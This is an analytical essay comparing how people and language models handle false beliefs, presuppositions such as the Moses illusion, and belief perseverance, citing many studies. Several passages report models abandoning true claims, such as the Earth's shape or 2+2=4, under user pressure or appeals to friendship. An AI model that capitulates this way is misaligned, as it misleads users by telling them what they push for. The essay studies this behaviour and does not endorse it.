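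Scale seems to help models work out what a character in a story knows. In a *false belief task*, one person puts an object somewhere and leaves, another person moves it, and the reader has to say where the first person will look. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) covers 41 open models. According to the summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what a character knew, but the statistics of language didn't fully explain how people respond. People may draw on something that text doesn't supply, though not necessarily perception. A model that falls short might only need better training on text.

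In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The model correctly answered that somebody who couldn't see inside would expect chocolate, but it gave the same answer when he changed the story to make the bag transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work that traced many such errors to gaps in models' world knowledge, since a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when researchers stated what followed from the change. This counts against the idea that only perception could supply the missing assumption, since a sentence was enough.

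Text also contains indirect evidence for many things it never states. Few people write that tea falls out of an upturned mug, but much writing about lids, stains and saucers makes sense only if it does. Models can learn from such evidence, for example when the verb tenses in documents imply a current year that few of them mention. People also learn many of their certainties from testimony. Nobody perceives that the earth existed long before their birth, or that the name their parents use is the one on their birth certificate. A difference in origin can therefore help predict which assumptions a model lacks, but it doesn't show that an assumption learned from text must play a different role once the model has it.

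There is less evidence about tool use. An agent that acts through software observes the results of its actions, but deleting a file teaches it about files, not physical objects such as mugs. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training included images or actions. Both could read a story in which someone turns a full mug of tea upside down to read the maker's mark, then sits down to work at the same table. If only the text-trained model fails to mention the spill when asked what the person should do next, then training on images or actions helped the other model account for it.

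### Keeping a belief without being able to defend it

Sokol and colleagues suggest that people often need to be stubborn about central beliefs to learn anything. They expect people to protect a commitment less if they picked it up in a single conversation. The classic experiments on *belief perseverance*, the tendency to keep a belief after losing the evidence for it, show that people are stubborn, but not that they reserve this stubbornness for central beliefs.

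In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard showed students 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the real note in each. The researchers told some students they had got 24 right and others that they had got 10 right, regardless of their answers. They later explained that they had fixed these scores in advance. Students given the high score still rated their own ability higher than those given the low one, even though the skill has little practical importance and they had believed they had it for only a few minutes.

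People can also resist evidence by judging it more harshly when it contradicts their views. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave two invented studies to 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against. One study suggested that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing and reported holding its view more strongly afterward.

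Even when people have no stake in the answer, they often update too little. In 1968, Ward Edwards described experiments with two bags of poker chips. One bag is 70% red and the other 70% blue, and the experimenter picks one at random and draws 12 chips from it, putting each back. Suppose 8 are red and 4 are blue. The likelihood ratio for the mostly red bag is

$$\frac{0.7^8\times0.3^4}{0.3^8\times0.7^4}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^4\approx 30$$

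so the probability that it is the mostly red bag is about 97%. Most people answer between 70% and 80%. The correct shift is 14.7 decibans, and theirs is between 3.7 and 6.0, or roughly a quarter to two-fifths of what it should be. Edwards called this *conservatism*.

People underreact to evidence in some tasks and overreact in others. In 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to judge from a short description whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer. The answers hardly depended on whether the description came from a group with 30% engineers or one with 70%, so people gave the description far too much weight. Because the error depends on the task, comparing people's underreaction with poker chips to Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice about the latitudes of cities doesn't isolate a difference between humans and models.

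People give in to pressure as well. In Solomon Asch's experiments, published in the 1950s, 123 students judged which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Alone, people almost never make mistakes on this task. With the actors present, the students agreed with the wrong answer on about 37% of the 12 critical trials, and about three-quarters of them did so at least once. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as having capitulated after a single lapse, and most of Asch's students would have capitulated by that standard.

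Whether it is good to resist an argument depends on the argument. Being unable to answer one is often weak evidence that its conclusion is true. Suppose a skilled opponent could find an argument you can't answer against 90% of false claims and 80% of true ones. Hearing such an argument against your claim would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If you were 99% confident, your confidence should fall to about 98.9%. Someone who still believes in the moon landing after losing a debate about it is therefore responding to the evidence quite well.

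The students in the suicide note experiment had no such excuse, because the researchers had withdrawn the only scores they had. The students in the death penalty experiment had a partial excuse. It is reasonable to look harder at a study that conflicts with much of what you know, but not to become more confident after reading one study on each side. A model that copied all of human stubbornness would copy these faults too. We would want it to resist selectively, which neither the humans in these experiments nor the models under pressure did very reliably.

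### Missing a false presupposition

Most people who hear "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know that the man with the ark was Noah. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported this *Moses illusion* in 1981. According to an article on Brewminate, 80% of participants missed the error, even though the researchers had warned them that some questions would contain one. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, gives an average of 52.3% over four questions in Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, so the higher figure probably refers to the Moses question alone. When a second experiment reworded the questions as statements to judge true or false, the average fell to 26.5%, so there is no single human rate to compare a model with.

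Readers can overlook a false assumption even when they know the correct fact. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, describe readers who miss the error in a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean and later show that they know it is the Pacific. Models show the same gap in matched tests with direct and loaded questions.

The best matched comparison uses a set of questions that Brenda Hannon and Meredyth Daneman wrote for people in 2001. One asks, "Snoopy is a black and white cat in what famous Charles Schulz comic strip?" Snoopy is a dog. Other versions replace "dog" with a less similar word, such as "mouse". Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, gave 54 of these sentences to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. As in the human experiment, the instructions were to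 answer each question or to report an error. The table shows how often each noticed the error, with the human figures from Büttner's summary:

| | Similar word ("cat") | Less similar word ("mouse") |
|---|---|---|
| People | 53–56% | 64–68% |
| ChatGPT, January 2023 | 13% | 17% |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.2% | 1.7% |

On these questions, people noticed the errors about four times as often as ChatGPT did. Part of the gap may come from differences in knowledge. Participants in the human experiment were tested on whether they knew the relevant facts, but Cai and colleagues don't describe a similar check on the models. The models are also more than three years old, so the comparison would have to be repeated before it could be applied to 2026 models. That would require new questions, because the one about Moses must by now appear in training data thousands of times.

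Cai and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT has a humanlike tendency to overlook errors, because it noticed fewer when the wrong word was similar to the right one. The evidence is weak. The difference was only four percentage points and was no longer significant when they excluded the questions that the human study had used as examples.

A low detection rate may also reflect reluctance to report an error rather than inability to see one. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, separated these explanations in people. They had 27 students study the true facts, such as "Noah took two animals of each kind on the ark", and then answer questions, some of them distorted. The students knew to reply "can't say" to a distorted question, but they answered 29% of these as if nothing were wrong. This fell to 24% when the study sentence had "NOAH" in capitals, and rose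 to 33% when it had "TWO" in capitals. But the capitals that reduced these errors also made the students somewhat more likely to reject ordinary questions, and their ability to tell distorted questions from ordinary ones hadn't reliably changed.

*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports a similar trade-off. People who read the questions in a hard-to-read font noticed more distortions but answered fewer ordinary questions correctly. Models that check presuppositions before answering have the same problem, so comparisons of humans with models should report false alarms as well as errors caught. ChatGPT raised no false alarms on Hannon and Daneman's questions, which suggests it was cautious about objecting and might have caught more errors with a different instruction.

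The task affects how many errors people notice as much as the font does. In another experiment by Kamas and colleagues, people who only had to look for distortions caught 62% of them, while those who also had to answer the questions caught 40%. Errors are also harder to spot when the question presupposes them. In a 1993 study that Büttner summarizes, Stephen Barton and Anthony Sanford asked where to bury people after an accident, but used words for people who were still alive. The error was noticed by 60% of participants when the question said "survivors", but by 17.5% when it said "injured", "wounded" or "maimed", which only presuppose that the people are alive.

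Models may also accept a false premise out of cooperation, and research on people suggests a way to test this. Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit argued in 1991 that if people noticed an error and politely ignored it, they should find reporting errors easier than ignoring them. Instead, people were faster and more accurate when told to ignore errors and answer the intended question. They concluded that people only partially compare a question with memory, so Moses can pass for Noah in a question about the ark, but Nixon couldn't. A tester could give a model both instructions. Cooperation is a good explanation if the model reports nearly every error when told to look for them and few otherwise, but probably not if it misses them either way.

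Early and smaller models often answered "two" to the Moses question. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that it would be inconsistent to take this as proof that a model can't check facts, since we don't take the same answer from a person as proof that they can't. This seems right, but it leaves open how often models do check.

### Taking more for granted than people do

*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave people and more recent models the same task. The sentence "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" might take for granted that Jack has a wetsuit, or only that he has one if he dives. "If Sara likes coffee, she will bring her wetsuit" is different because liking coffee has nothing to do with owning a wetsuit. 120 people and four models read 90 sentences of this kind and rated how likely the presupposed fact was, from 0 to 7.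 The instructions were to assume that the speaker was honest, reliable and cooperative.

People gave their highest ratings, about 5.3 on average, when the possession was common and the condition relevant to it. They gave much lower ratings when the condition was irrelevant. The two larger models did the opposite. These are the models' average ratings for sentences without any added context:

| | Relevant condition | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant |
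|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.60 | 6.53 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 5.83 | 5.93 | 6.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.37 | 6.20 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.60 | 4.83 | 5.17 |

Azin and colleagues treat the human pattern as the standard and conclude that the models rely on surface cues. They cite GPT-5, which rated the wetsuit equally likely for the diver and the coffee drinker. But the theory they start from doesn't clearly support the human pattern. On that theory, if a condition makes a presupposition much more likely, listeners take the presupposition to hold only under that condition. Otherwise, they take it to hold outright. Liking coffee doesn't explain why Sara would have a wetsuit, so an honest speaker who mentions "her wetsuit" must be taking for granted that she has one. The rating for an irrelevant condition should therefore be higher, as GPT-5's was.

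The people may have doubted the speaker, despite the instructions, because the sentence about Sara is so odd. If so, they let what they knew about wetsuits count against a presupposition that GPT-5 and Gemini accepted. This is only one interpretation, and the high averages could partly reflect how each model uses a rating scale. But the interpretation fits the models' tendency to build on false presuppositions elsewhere.

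The models also ranked the sentences quite differently than people did. Qwen's ratings came closest, with a correlation of 0.38 when each sentence came with a detail such as the person's home city. GPT-5's ratings did not correlate significantly with the human ratings, with or without this detail. But when another model scored the explanations using a checklist drawn from linguistic theory, GPT-5's were the best of the four and Qwen's were among the worst. Resembling people and reasoning well are different goals here, so a study that measures only resemblance can't show that a model makes the right background assumptions.

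### Keeping track of who believes what

A user and a model may rely on different assumptions, so the model has to keep the user's beliefs apart from its own. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. The 15 models confirmed the belief 92.1% of the time when X was true, but only 54.4% when X was false.

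These models are old now. Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises a later version of the study, which covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. Models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for earlier models. For beliefs attributed to someone else ("Mary believes that…"), the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% when the belief was false. They can evidently represent that a person believes something false, but they do worse when that person is the user, because they tend to correct the user instead of answering the question.

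*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) supports this explanation with tests of ten open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models were 28 percentage points more accurate for true claims than for false ones with "I believe", and 50 points more accurate with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed to −14 points, because the models had trouble confirming that the user doubted something true. The failures therefore depend on whether the user is mistaken rather than whether the claim is false, as we would expect if the models tend to correct users.

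The models also confirmed fewer false beliefs when they mainly used their written reasoning to check whether the claim was true (25.1%, compared with 75.8% otherwise). This could be because some prompts encourage both fact-checking and mistakes, so the researchers also changed the instructions. For the four positive expressions, such as "believe" and "think", forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, while requiring it lowered accuracy to 37.2%.

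Nguyen and Salim call this *task confusion*, meaning that the model takes a question about the user's belief as a question about the world. In this report's terms, the model has a background assumption about what the user wants, and a one-sentence instruction is often enough to displace it. The models still failed on about a fifth of false claims after the instruction, so task confusion may not explain all the errors. Nguyen and Salim also didn't test people. In ordinary conversation, someone who says "I believe the shop is open" usually wants to talk about the shop, and a person might reply "no, it closed at five". The models may have learned this reasonable human habit and applied it to a question where it gives the wrong answer.

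### Whether models have any bedrock

Sokol and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that a person's reasons eventually end in certainties that the person keeps without having to defend them, whereas current models have no such certainties, and for them it is "argument all the way down". The researchers limit this conclusion to the claims and challenges they tested, and accept that models might have core beliefs elsewhere.

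One reply is that the dialogues tested the wrong assumptions. A model that agrees that 2 + 2 = 5 still treats the messages as coming from a user who wants an answer. It replies in the same language, as an assistant, and gives words their normal meanings. It doesn't argue for any of these assumptions, and nobody in the dialogues challenged most of them. If hinges show in how we act, as Wittgenstein thought, then assumptions about format, role and task are at least as promising candidates as facts about the shape of the Earth.

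The reply is too broad if it counts everything a model does regularly as bedrock. A thermostat always responds to temperature, but nobody would say it is certain that temperature matters. A candidate for bedrock should have content that could be false, be something the model relies on across many tasks, and survive challenges the model can't answer. The candidates do rather badly by this standard. One instruction often changes what a model takes its task to be, role-play changes who it speaks as, and a model that hasn't yet been trained as an assistant may not treat a message as a request.

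The demand for consistency is a better candidate for something the models protect. The models of February 2026 gave up their claim about the Earth's shape to stay consistent with their earlier concessions, when they could have taken back the concessions instead. Sokol and colleagues suggest that the earlier models, too, put coherence and argument ahead of any particular fact. If so, the models protect a standard for what to accept, like the standards of rationality that Schroeder considers more fundamental than any truism. But such a standard can't fully explain their behavior, since the earlier models also gave way to appeals to friendship.

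Researchers could test whether the demand for consistency is bedrock for a model by challenging it over the same 20 turns. A user would urge the model to accept that a statement and its denial can both be true, appeal to friendship, and point out that it learned its logic from data it can't check. If the model gave up consistency as readily as it gave up its claim about the Earth's shape, consistency wouldn't be bedrock either. If it maintained consistency for all 20 turns, the strong thesis that models have no bedrock would be false, though their bedrock would still be quite unlike a person's.

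Later training might also install the missing certainties. Sokol and colleagues accept that a commitment added this way could be as central as any other, but say the important question is whether the model also keeps it under challenges it wasn't trained to resist. A model that rejects familiar flat-Earth arguments but gives in to a new one has only learned some rebuttals, so researchers should write new challenges for each new model.

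### The matched human study

Sokol and colleagues propose giving people the same script. They predict that people will more often keep a claim while conceding that they can't answer the argument, and that when people do give in, they will do so by different routes. The first prediction needs the comparison with a minor river's length that the original experiment lacked, because stubbornness about the Earth's shape could otherwise be stubbornness about everything. The main possible results are:

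| People | Models | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Earth's shape, give up the river | Give up both equally easily | People protect central claims and models don't, as the strong thesis holds |
| Keep both | Give up both | People resist this kind of pressure better, but perhaps not because a claim is central |
| Keep the Earth's shape longer than the river | The same | Both protect central claims, though perhaps to different degrees |
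| Give up both equally easily | The same | The expectation about people is wrong, at least for this script |

The script would need changes for people, because the challenges about training data don't obviously apply to them. The nearest equivalent is to point out that the listener learned the Earth's shape from teachers and books they never checked. That is true of most people, and it would be interesting to see how many can say what is wrong with the inference. People can also walk away, so the researchers should count leaving separately from keeping the claim, and give models a way to end the conversation too.

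People and models should both answer again afterwards in private. When Asch let his students write down their answers instead of saying them aloud, they agreed with the actors much less often, so some had only been going along with the group. For a model, the closest equivalent is a later task in the same conversation where a wrong answer would affect someone else. If people privately go back to saying the Earth is round while models keep working as if it were flat, that would be a larger difference than any in their public answers.

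The second prediction is harder to test fairly, because running one model many times is like asking one person the same question many times. A better test would compare the variation among many separately trained models with the variation among people. Even if the models varied less, the most likely reason would be that they learned from much the same text, and their similarity wouldn't show whether they have any bedrock assumptions.
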